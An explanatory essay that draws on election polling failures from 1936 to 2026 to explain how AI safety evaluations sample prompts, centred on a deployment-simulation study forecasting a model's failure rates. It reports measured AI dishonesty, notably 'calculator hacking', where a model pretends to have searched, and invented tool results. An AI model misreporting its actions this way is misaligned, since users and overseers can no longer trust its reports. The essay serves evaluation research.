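# Lessons from election polling failures for designing AI evaluation samples

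## What do an election poll and a safety evaluation each try to estimate?

An election poll questions a few hundred or a few thousand people to estimate how millions will vote. A safety evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model behaves in an undesired way, such as helping someone plan an assault or claiming to have finished work that it has not done. Both use a small sample to draw a conclusion about a far larger set of events, most of which have not happened yet.

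Statisticians call the larger set that a sample is meant to represent the target population. For a poll, this is the votes that people will cast, and for an evaluation, it is the prompts that a model will receive after its release. A prompt here means whatever the user sends, together with the conversation so far. Pollsters have worked on estimating from samples since the 1930s, and after every election they can compare their estimates with the count. They failed conspicuously in 1936, 1948, 2016 and 2020, and changed their methods each time. AI developers have only just begun to make forecasts that anyone could check in this way, so they can learn from the pollsters' record.

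### One poll, from electorate to margin of error

On October 19 and 20, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the survey centre of Marist University asked voters which party's candidate for Congress they were more likely to support in their district. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) describes the procedure. The target population was the votes for the House of Representatives on November 3. No list of those votes can exist in October, so a pollster must draw the sample from a substitute list, called the sampling frame. Marist used a database of registered voters compiled by the firm L2. It drew its telephone sample at random from that database, and its online sample at random from panels of survey-takers whose members also appear there. In total, 1,289 registered voters took part: 282 spoke to an interviewer by phone, 740 responded by text and 267 responded online. Marist discarded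 web interviews in which the respondent failed an attention check.

The people who answer a poll never mirror the electorate exactly, so pollsters weight the sample, counting some respondents more than others until the totals match known figures for the population. Marist weighted by age, gender, income, race and education, and adjusted the regions for turnout in similar elections. It then also weighted respondents by their probability of voting, which a likely-voter model estimated. Marist Poll's *U.S. Midterm Elections, October 2026* (2026) reported 52% for the Democrats and 44% for the Republicans among likely voters, with a margin of error of ±3.8 points.

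That margin expresses sampling error, the gap between sample and population that arises because chance decides who ends up in the sample. For a simple random sample, in which everyone on the list has the same chance of selection, the formula for a proportion is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving a certain answer and n the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the square root comes to 0.0158 and the margin to ±3.1 points. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so 1,000 people serve about as well for a country as for a city. Precision is expensive, though: halving the margin takes four times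 as many interviews. Fox News gives its readers a plain interpretation. With about 1,200 interviews and a margin of ±3.0, a result of 47% means that the share among all voters very probably lies between 44% and 50%.

Weighting widens the margin of error because a sample that counts some people more than others gives less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. Marist reports a design effect of 1.82. Dividing its sample of 1,289 by 1.82 gives an effective sample size of about 708, which means that a simple random sample of 708 people would be as accurate. Putting 708 into the simple formula gives the ±3.7 that Marist published for registered voters. UMass Lowell's *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (2026) has 1,000 respondents and a stated margin of ±3.84, compared with ±3.1 from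 the simple formula, so its effective sample size is about 650.

Many readers of polls overlook that the reported margin of error applies to a single party's share. The margin on the lead between two parties is nearly twice as wide, so Marist's 8-point Democratic lead was compatible with a lead of about 1 to 15 points. The Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points, according to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. The poll's six-point error was therefore within the margin of error for the lead.

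### One evaluation, from prompts to a failure rate

The safety evaluation that most resembles such a poll comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave once ChatGPT users had it. They used deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real conversations that users had with an earlier model.

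Their target population was the prompts that GPT-5.4 would receive in ChatGPT, and nobody has a list of future prompts either. The sampling frame was a log of conversations with the preceding model, GPT-5.2, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also excluded temporary chats, employees' own traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, the API that other companies' software uses to call the model, and any conversation with a file attached. They drew user messages uniformly at random from what remained and cut off each conversation after the selected message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply.

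A poll's interviewer records each answer, and Williams and colleagues gave the equivalent job to a grader, another AI model (GPT-5 Thinking). It labelled each reply as showing or not showing each of 20 kinds of failure. The share of replies labelled with a given failure is the estimated prevalence of that failure. For "violent wrongdoing", which means complying with requests about violent harm or related crimes, Williams and colleagues forecast 15.9 cases per 100,000 replies. They fixed the forecast before looking at the held-out data, a sample of about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The rate in that sample was also 15.9, but the forecasts for several other categories were much less accurate.

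Every sampled message counted once, so the results were unweighted. The formula for sampling error is the same as for a poll. The sample contained roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. At that size, a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 corresponds to about 32 failures, and the 95% margin is ±5.5 per 100,000, a third of the estimate. Because failures are so rare, the estimate is less precise in relative terms than a national poll's, even though the sample is 200 times as large. The paper's error bars show one standard error, so they are about half as wide as the 95% margins a pollster would draw.

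Polls and safety evaluations are also checked against different kinds of results. After a poll, election officials who had no part in it count every vote. After a safety evaluation, the failure rate following release is itself estimated from a sample, labelled by the same grader as the forecast. If the grader misses some kind of failure, it will probably do so both times, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

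### What the margin leaves out

The errors of many polls do not largely cancel, as they would if chance were the only problem. Morris puts the average Democratic lead in polls from the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign at about 9 points, five points below the actual margin. In 2024, a relatively good year for polling, the polls erred in the other direction. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by a task force of the American pollsters' professional association, examined 611 polls from the final two weeks and found that they overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points on average.

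Survey researchers have a framework for the rest, total survey error, which treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. Sampling error is only the part that the formula can compute. The other parts have counterparts in an evaluation:

| Error | Where it enters Marist's poll | Where it enters OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Voters missing from L2's database | Enterprise, Codex and other traffic missing from the log |
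| Nonresponse | People who do not answer | Users who opt out of sharing their data |
| Measurement | Respondents who misjudge whether they will vote | Unrealistic simulation, or a wrong label from the grader |
| Adjustment | Demographic and likely-voter weights | Almost none, since the team did not weight |

Coverage error arises when part of the target population is missing from the sampling frame. Marist's telephone sample covered only the contiguous United States, so voters in Alaska and Hawaii had no chance of being called. That omission is probably harmless. Leaving out ChatGPT conversations with attachments is more likely to matter, because people who upload a contract or a medical scan may well ask for different things from other users.

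Nonresponse biases a poll when the people who don't take part differ from those who do. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republican supporters to take pre-election surveys that year. Interviewing ten times as many people would have reduced the margin of error but left the same imbalance. In a safety evaluation, the model always answers, but users who opted out are missing from the logs. Evaluators cannot tell from the remaining logs whether those users' conversations go wrong more often.

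Measurement error is the difference between the recorded answer and the true one. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) points out that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote and tend to say what they hope to do. Dimock also describes paid fakers and automated accounts posing as respondents in opt-in online polls. OpenAI's largest forecasting miss, on "calculator hacking", was also a measurement error. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Because the forecast was based on only three or four cases, chance might explain a rate of about 5, but not 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

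Graders also add error to an evaluation's result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts the survey framework under the name "total evaluation error". In one application, three AI judges rated 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the prompt to the judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Conventional standard errors ignore the choice of judge, and in Messing's safety and ideology applications they were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding test items makes this understatement worse, because it shrinks the conventional standard error without reducing the result's dependence on the judge. Even the corrected standard errors reflect only how consistent the scores are. Messing leaves it to checks against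 outside data to establish whether the judges are right and whether the items cover what they are meant to.

Adjustment error comes from the pollster's own corrections. Marist had the Democrats 10 points ahead among registered voters. The likely-voter weight cut this lead to 8, further from the eventual margin of 14. One poll proves little, but Morris reviewed the public polls of 2026 and also blames turnout models for most of the miss.

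### How often, and whether at all

The comparison between election polls and safety evaluations has limits. Unlike voters, prompts can't be counted. Every vote has the same weight, but one reply that helps somebody build a weapon may matter more than a million invented citations. Some users also try to make the model fail, which has no real parallel among voters.

Partly because some harms are more severe than others, evaluations serve two purposes, which Williams and colleagues call intertwined. The first is to estimate how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Like a poll, this is an estimate of prevalence, and it calls for a representative sample. The second is to find out whether a severe failure can occur at all. A single case is enough to show that it can, so the evaluator does best to search where failure seems most likely. A representative sample would make such a failure harder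 to find, because a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million.

Most existing test sets are better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they occur. Developers write the prompts by hand, generate them with a model, or pick them from real traffic because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Models often recognise the resulting prompts as a test. Because developers do not draw the prompts from a sampling frame with known chances of selection, the share that a model fails does not estimate its failure rate on any population of real prompts, even with a margin of error attached.

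OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, show how much a model's failure rate on a test can differ from its rate in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21.0% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of those about sexual content. Williams and colleagues found the opposite order in real use, with 63.4 cases of harassment and 110.2 of sexual content per 100,000 replies. The model failed none of the extremism prompts, but its rate in real use was 4.6 per 100,000. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on violent-wrongdoing prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in real use fell by more than a third. A developer can learn a good deal about where GPT-5.4 still fails from the 21% figure for harassment, but that figure is far above the roughly 0.06% rate that users encountered.

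## Why did the polls of 1936 and 1948 fail, and what did probability sampling repair?

In autumn 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots to Americans, asking whether they would vote for Franklin Roosevelt, the Democratic president, or Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas. It took the addresses mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, and added club rosters, city directories and some lists of registered voters. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, a textbook exercise that works through the original returns, reports that 2,376,523 ballots came back. Of these, 54% were for Landon and 41% for Roosevelt. On election day, Roosevelt won 60.8% of the vote and Landon 36.5%.

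The *Literary Digest* had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In its final report, which History Matters reprints, the magazine cited that record and presented its totals as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer compared the magazine's earlier polls with the results, state by state. The 1928 poll overstated the Republican share in every state, and by 5 points nationally, but few readers minded because Herbert Hoover won by 17 points and the poll still named the right winner. In 1932 the errors averaged close to zero, so an editor who checked only the latest election would have found little to correct.

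George Gallup, who had founded his polling institute the year before, forecast a Roosevelt victory from far fewer interviews, about 50,000 according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. He also mailed postcards to 3,000 people on the same kinds of lists the *Digest* used, and predicted that its poll would show Roosevelt with 44% of the two-party vote; it showed 43%. Since 3,000 postcards produced nearly the same wrong answer as ten million, chance could not have caused the error.

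### The lists or the returns

Gallup and his fellow pollsters blamed the *Literary Digest*'s mailing lists of people with telephones and cars. In the Depression, these people were better off than other voters and presumably more Republican, so the poll would have suffered from coverage error. Textbooks repeated this account for generations. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that most of the error came from nonresponse instead, because Landon's supporters were keener to return their ballots.

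The best evidence comes from a survey that Gallup's institute ran in May 1937. Interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether the *Digest* had sent them a ballot and whether they had returned it. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the responses in 1988. He found that owners of telephones and cars had, as a group, voted for Roosevelt, and that the *Digest* would have predicted the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it. But by his rough calculation, the *Digest*'s mailing lists accounted for 11 points of the error, and people not returning their ballots accounted for 7.

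Lusinchi weighted the same survey to match known totals and divided the error differently between the lists and the response. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the vote for the two main candidates. His share was an estimated 56.6% among everyone on the magazine's lists and 42.9% among those who returned a ballot. By these estimates, the lists lowered Roosevelt's share by 5.9 points, and differences in who responded lowered it by another 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the lists sent in their ballots, compared with fewer than a fifth of Roosevelt's.

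Neither split is precise. Only 764 people in the survey remembered receiving a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. The survey also overstated Roosevelt's vote by 5 points, and Lusinchi had no independent total for correcting the nonrespondents' answers. But two other pieces of evidence also point to the returns as a source of the error. Cahalan drew a random sample of 693 people from the telephone names that the *Digest* had used in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and interviewed them by phone. Of these people, 47% had voted for Roosevelt, close enough to the city's even split that chance could explain the gap, yet Landon's supporters were twice as likely to have returned their ballots. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the magazine mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, so telephone and car ownership could hardly have distorted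 those lists much, yet its results were as wrong as elsewhere.

Better lists would therefore have helped, but they could not have fixed the poll, and neither could balancing the returns by wealth. In the 1937 survey, Landon's supporters were more likely than Roosevelt's to report returning their ballots, both among people with a car and a telephone and among people with neither, although the second group was very small. Lusinchi suggests that many Landon supporters were angry about Roosevelt's New Deal and took the ballot as a chance to show it.

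### What the 1932 vote could have corrected

The *Digest*'s postcard also asked people how they had voted in 1932, and the magazine printed those answers without using them. In 2017, the statisticians Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick used those answers to reweight the poll. Of the respondents who recalled a vote in 1932, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, while the Republican share of the actual vote was just under 40%. Lohr and Brick counted each respondent who recalled voting Republican as 0.78 of a person and each who recalled voting Democratic as 1.20. They also assigned weights to supporters of smaller parties and to people who had not voted or did not say.

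Chance and colleagues repeated the calculation. Before weighting, Roosevelt carried 16 states with 161 electoral votes. After weighting, he carried 26 states with 276 votes, just over the 266 he needed but far short of the actual result of 523 to 8. The magazine would have named the right winner, but the weighted poll still underestimated his support. Runestone Academy calculates that it gave him 49.7% of the national two-party vote, 7 points better than the raw returns but 13 points too low.

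The remaining error came from within the groups. Weighting by past vote assumes that the respondents who recalled voting for Roosevelt in 1932 were typical of everyone who had voted for him. Runestone's figures imply that about 26% of these respondents now backed Landon. Roosevelt's national share of the vote rose between the two elections, so he is unlikely to have lost a quarter of his earlier supporters. Those who had turned against him were probably much more likely to return the card. Counting each former Roosevelt voter 1.20 times brought the group to the right size, but it also increased the number of excess defectors by the same factor.

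### Why 2.4 million answers did not help

The simple margin-of-error formula gives ±0.06 points for the *Digest* poll, but the error in Roosevelt's share was about 300 times as large. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact expression for errors of this kind.

Take every member of the population and record two numbers. R is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. G is the person's answer, here 1 for a Roosevelt vote and 0 for any other. The average of R is f, the share of the population that responds. The share for Roosevelt in the sample is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true share from this leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Hence

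error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), with p the true share. Meng describes the three factors as data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The equation is pure algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

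For the *Digest*, the population is the 45.6 million people who voted in 1936, so f is 0.052 and the square root comes to 4.265. With a true share of 0.608, σ is 0.488. The poll put Roosevelt at 0.4094, an error of −0.1986. Solving for the correlation gives

ρ = −0.1986 / (4.265 × 0.488) ≈ −0.095

In most research, a correlation below 0.1 would count as weak. If everyone voted as they had told the magazine, its returns included 7.8% of all Landon voters and 3.5% of all Roosevelt voters. If twice as many of each had replied, each candidate's share of the returns would have been the same.

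The same figures give the effective sample size. A simple random sample of n voters has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to 0.1986 gives n = σ²/0.1986² = 0.238/0.0394, or about 6. On this measure, the *Digest* poll, with 2.4 million respondents, was about as accurate as a random sample of six voters would be on average. Some samples of six would have been closer to the truth than the *Digest*, and others further away.

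Meng's own example comes from the 2016 election. He used a large academic survey to estimate the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump, and found it to be about −0.005, one-nineteenth of the *Digest*'s. With that degree of bias, responses from 1% of eligible voters, roughly 2.3 million people, would have an effective sample size of about 400. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) expresses the same bias as a difference of 0.001 in the probability of answering, which is a tenth of the overall 1% response rate. In an evenly split race, 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else would respond, so the poll would put Trump's share at 47.5% instead of 50%.

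Adding more data to a biased sample makes an analyst more confident in a wrong number, because the stated margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. Meng calls this the big data paradox. The analyst can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. Pollsters can calculate it only after the votes are counted, and a similar problem affects anyone who studies a log of conversations from users who agreed to share them.

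### Quotas and the election of 1948

Gallup, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper all owed their reputations to 1936, when they had beaten the *Digest* with what they called scientific polls. Twelve years later all three forecast that the Republican Thomas Dewey would defeat President Harry Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* sets their final figures, in rounded percentages, beside the result:

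| | Truman | Dewey | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Gallup | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Roper | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Election | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Gallup understated Truman's vote share by about 5 points in 1948. He had understated Roosevelt's by about 7 in 1936, but the press treated that poll as a triumph because Roosevelt won by so much that Gallup still named the right winner. When people judge a pollster by whether he names the winner, his polls can be biased for years without hurting his reputation, as the *Digest*'s were.

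The three organisations used quota samples. A head office decided how many people of each kind the sample should contain, such as men and women, younger and older people, and poor and well-off people, and gave each interviewer a share of the total. Interviewers could question anyone they liked within those quotas. Gallup's quotas in the 1930s covered state, urban or rural residence, sex, age, income and party preference. He wanted the sample to represent voters rather than the whole population, so he included lower proportions of women, Black people and poor people than in the census.

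The quotas might be wrong, since no official figures showed exactly who voted. Even with perfect quotas, the interviewers' choices could bias the sample, because they preferred safe neighbourhoods and approachable people. An interviewer who needed two poor men over forty would probably take the two who were easiest to find and most willing to talk. If such men leaned more to Dewey than other poor men over forty, the pollster could not tell from the quotas. In Meng's terms, quotas remove only the part of the correlation explained by age, sex or income. Because the three pollsters shared this weakness, their agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

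Some statisticians had made this point before the 1948 polls. Lusinchi's later article on those polls quotes W. Edwards Deming, who argued in 1947 that years of apparently good results could not turn a sample chosen by judgment into a probability sample. Without a reason why the method should work, a good record was no objective basis for predicting how the next survey would perform.

The pollsters also stopped too early. Roper quit sampling on September 9, almost eight weeks before the election, according to the Missouri Secretary of State. Gallup and Crossley had finished most of their interviews by mid-October, and the polling historian W. Joseph Campbell argues in Brink News that they missed a decisive late swing to Truman. Gallup's first explanation was similar. He told Time that Truman had won back voters from the third-party candidate Henry Wallace, and that many respondents who had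 said they were undecided had voted for Truman.

### The committee's verdict

Within ten days of the 1948 election, the Social Science Research Council appointed a committee to investigate. Its staff, led by the statistician Frederick Mosteller, published a full report in 1949, *The Pre-Election Polls of 1948*, which blamed both how the pollsters collected their data and how they used it. Quota interviewing had brought in too few people with little schooling, who leaned toward Truman. The pollsters had also largely ignored undecided voters, or assumed they would split like everyone else, and had not checked for changes at the end of the campaign. About one voter in seven decided in the last two weeks, and about three-quarters of them chose Truman.

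Those figures imply that late deciders added about 7 points to Truman's national margin, which would account for much of Gallup's 10-point error on the margin between the candidates. The 7 points are probably an overestimate, because some late deciders had probably leaned towards Truman all along, and people questioned after an election tend to remember having voted for the winner, as they did in Gallup's 1937 survey. A late swing of this size cannot explain all of Roper's error on the margin, which was about 20 points.

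The committee thought the pollsters had predicted Dewey's victory with more confidence than their methods justified. It urged them to interview closer to election day, study turnout and undecided voters, use probability sampling more, and be more frank with the public about the likely error.

The committee did not make the choice between quotas and probability sampling central to its report. In Lusinchi's view, the council did not want to draw attention to a dispute among survey researchers over their most important tool while Congress was debating whether the planned National Science Foundation should fund the social sciences. The report's lack of emphasis on that choice is therefore weak evidence that quotas did little harm.

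Gallup's longer record, compiled by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves in their textbook *Statistics*, is more informative. Using quotas and samples of about 50,000, Gallup understated the Democrat's share in all four elections from 1936 to 1948, by 7, 3, 2 and 5 points. He then moved to probability methods. His error on the winner's share was still more than 4 points in 1952, but it ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 points in the next five elections, even though he conducted fewer than 9,000 interviews for each. He also polled closer to election day and paid more attention to who would vote, so random selection does not explain all of the improvement.

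### Neyman's case for random selection

The theory behind the change predated both failures. In 1934 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman compared two ways of building a representative sample. The researcher could pick units so that the sample matched the population on known characteristics, which is called purposive selection, or divide the population into groups, called strata, and select at random within each.

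Neyman's main example came from Italy, where Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had needed to keep a sample of the records from a national census. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics closely matched the national averages, but the sample often differed from the census on other characteristics. Neyman showed that purposive selection gives a sound estimate only if the quantity of interest depends on the matching variables in the way the researcher assumes. Random selection within strata doesn't require this assumption, which researchers usually lack the data to check.

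A stratified poll estimates the overall share by adding up the share in each stratum, multiplied by that stratum's part of the population:

estimate = Σ W × p̂

variance = Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n

Here W is the stratum's part of the population, p the true share within it, p̂ the share in the sample and n the number of interviews there. Only variation within the strata adds to the error, because the researcher has fixed how many people come from each. Suppose half the voters live in cities and vote 80% Democratic, and half live elsewhere and vote 20% Democratic. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of ±3.1 points. With 500 interviews in each half, the margin falls to ±2.5 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 1,560.

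Neyman also showed that, for a given total number of interviews, the error is smallest when each stratum receives interviews in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. Large groups with divided opinions therefore get the most. The sample no longer mirrors the population, but this does no harm because the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and can weight by its inverse. For example, someone with one chance in 5,000 of being selected represents 5,000 people.

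A quota sample can contain exactly the same number of people from every group as a stratified random sample, but the interviewer chooses those people instead of drawing them at random from each group.

### From theory to the doorstep and the telephone

Random selection seemed to require a list of everyone in the population, and the United States had no list of adults. According to Lusinchi, the quota pollsters accepted random sampling where a list existed, such as a list of a magazine's subscribers, but not for the general public. Federal statisticians solved the problem in the late 1930s and 1940s with area sampling, in which the researcher samples places first, then people within them.

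A researcher might draw counties at random, then city blocks or small rural areas within those counties, then homes within the blocks, and finally one adult in each home. Fieldworkers need to list only the homes on the selected blocks. A person's overall chance of selection is the product of the chances at each stage. If a county has one chance in 20, a block one in 50, a home one in 10 and an adult one in 2, that chance is one in 20,000. The interviewer goes to the assigned address, returns if nobody is home, and may not substitute a more willing neighbour.

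Area sampling is somewhat less precise than its number of interviews suggests, because neighbours resemble each other. With ten interviews on a block and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so 1,450 interviews are as precise as 1,000 from a simple random sample. Area sampling is also slow and expensive, and cost was a serious concern for pollsters who sold results to newspapers every week. Roper tried probability sampling in some of his 1949 surveys, without success.

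The telephone eventually made random selection cheap. By the 1970s about nine in ten American homes had one, and pollsters no longer needed directories, which left out unlisted numbers. In random-digit dialling, a computer adds random final digits to the area codes and exchanges in use, so listed and unlisted homes have the same chance of a call. Most of the possible numbers belonged to businesses or were unassigned. Warren Mitofsky and Joseph Waksberg reduced the wasted calls with a method in which the interviewer first tries one number from a block of a hundred consecutive numbers, and calls more from that block only if the first one reaches a home. The interviewer then selects an adult in the home by a fixed rule, such as choosing the one with the most recent birthday, because the person who answers the phone is not a random member of the household.

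### What random selection guarantees

Under simple random sampling, a person's chance of selection does not depend on how that person will vote. Meng's correlation is then zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For the electorate of 1936 that is 0.00015, more than 600 times smaller than the *Digest*'s figure. As the population grows, the correlation shrinks at the rate needed to cancel the effect of population size on the error, so population size drops out of the formula for the margin of error.

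The guarantee applies to every question on the survey, including those whose answers nobody knows how to explain. A pollster with a random sample doesn't have to know in advance which characteristics matter, as a quota pollster does, and can state how large the error is likely to be before anyone counts a vote. Any single sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, and the guarantee covers only people on the sampling frame who respond when selected.

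Far fewer of the people selected for polls now respond. The Pew Research Center's response rate in telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, so the *Digest*'s 24% would be high today. Pollsters can still select people at random, but the final sample depends mostly on who chooses to answer.

A low response rate does not produce bias on its own. If supporters of both parties respond at 6%, their shares in the sample are right on average. But if 6.3% of Democrats and 5.7% of Republicans respond in an evenly divided electorate, the sample will be 52.5% Democratic and the lead will be wrong by 5 points. With 1,000 respondents, the effective sample size is then about 290, and more interviews can never raise it above 400.

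The same relative gap would cause the same error at a response rate of 60%. But a high response rate limits how large the error can be. If 90% of an evenly divided sample responds and all the nonrespondents are Democrats, the Democrats' share would still be 44%. If 6% responds, the respondents could in principle all belong to one party. Random selection still keeps the interviewer's preferences out of the sample and, with a good sampling frame, limits coverage error. Pollsters depend on weighting to correct for people who refuse. They increasingly weight by past vote, which would have cut the *Digest*'s error by only about a third.

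## Can prompts be drawn at random from real use?

Pollsters had to build their sampling frames from city blocks and telephone exchanges, but an AI developer with a product on the market already has a frame in its stored logs of users' conversations with the current model. A computer can pick prompts from those logs so that each has a known chance of selection. The developer's staff then don't choose the prompts, much as interviewers didn't choose whom to interview under area sampling. Drawing a prompt takes almost no effort, and the model replies to every one.

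The usage log is in some respects a better sampling frame than any list of voters, but it is incomplete and contains only prompts sent to an older model.

### From a logged conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues sample user messages at random. If they draw the fourth of six messages that a user sent to GPT-5.2, the unreleased model receives the first four messages and GPT-5.2's replies to the first three. It then writes its own reply to the fourth message, and the grader labels only that reply.

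The new model continues a conversation that another model began. The new model might have answered the first question better, and the user might then never have sent the fourth message. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully, so they simulated only one.

The team first runs an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list, then fixes the graders' instructions and counts the failures. Applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. That was an easy test, since calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

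Real prompts are harder to reuse for coding agents than for chat, because an agent edits files, runs programs and sends requests over the network. An unreleased model that did so on live systems could cause the damage researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

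The forecasting study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 failure categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if 10 replies in 100,000 failed, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7.

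OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real traffic, so that any quirks of the simulation affect both sets of results. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

### A test set chosen for its failures

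OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also come from real use, so they are as realistic as the random sample, but they consist of cases that earlier models handled badly. The GPT-5 system card described the set as representative of production data, while the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cautions that its error rates are not those of average traffic.

Williams and colleagues checked how well each method predicted whether a failure would become more or less common from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, and the study spans three changes of model, which gives 27 cases:

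| Change in the real failure rate | Cases | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation was much better at predicting the large changes. On the small ones, neither method did much better than a coin toss.

The score of 12 to 7 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation got the direction right in these cases, but its forecasts of 1 or 2 cases per 100,000 rest on a few replies at most. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10.

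The researchers also compared forecasts of the rates themselves. To convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales through three earlier models' scores and real rates in each category, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. One of the line's largest errors was for help with nonviolent illegal acts. Earlier models had failed between 8% and 16% of the Challenging Prompts in that category, but GPT-5.4 failed none, so the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. But the line was more accurate than the simulation for harassment, self-harm and graphic violence.

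Six out of nine is thin evidence. The researchers also corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, which made those estimates stronger, and they do not present the result as confirmatory. An even simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had, was harder to beat, and the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8.

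A test set chosen for difficulty misleads in the same way as a biased list of voters. A pollster who interviews only people who left their party at the last election may learn a lot about them, but will miss loyal voters who are about to leave for the first time. Similarly, suppose an old model fails on 100 prompts in a million, and those 100 become the test set. If the new model fails on only 10 of them, but also on 80 prompts that the old one handled well, failures fall by 90% on the test set but by only 10% in real use.

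Chance adds to the distortion, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If a model fails a prompt one time in five, staff who happen to see the failure may add the prompt to the set. The same model will then pass it four times in five and seem to have improved without having changed. Builders of a difficult test set deliberately create the correlation between selection and outcome that the *Digest* created by accident, because they want failures to study.

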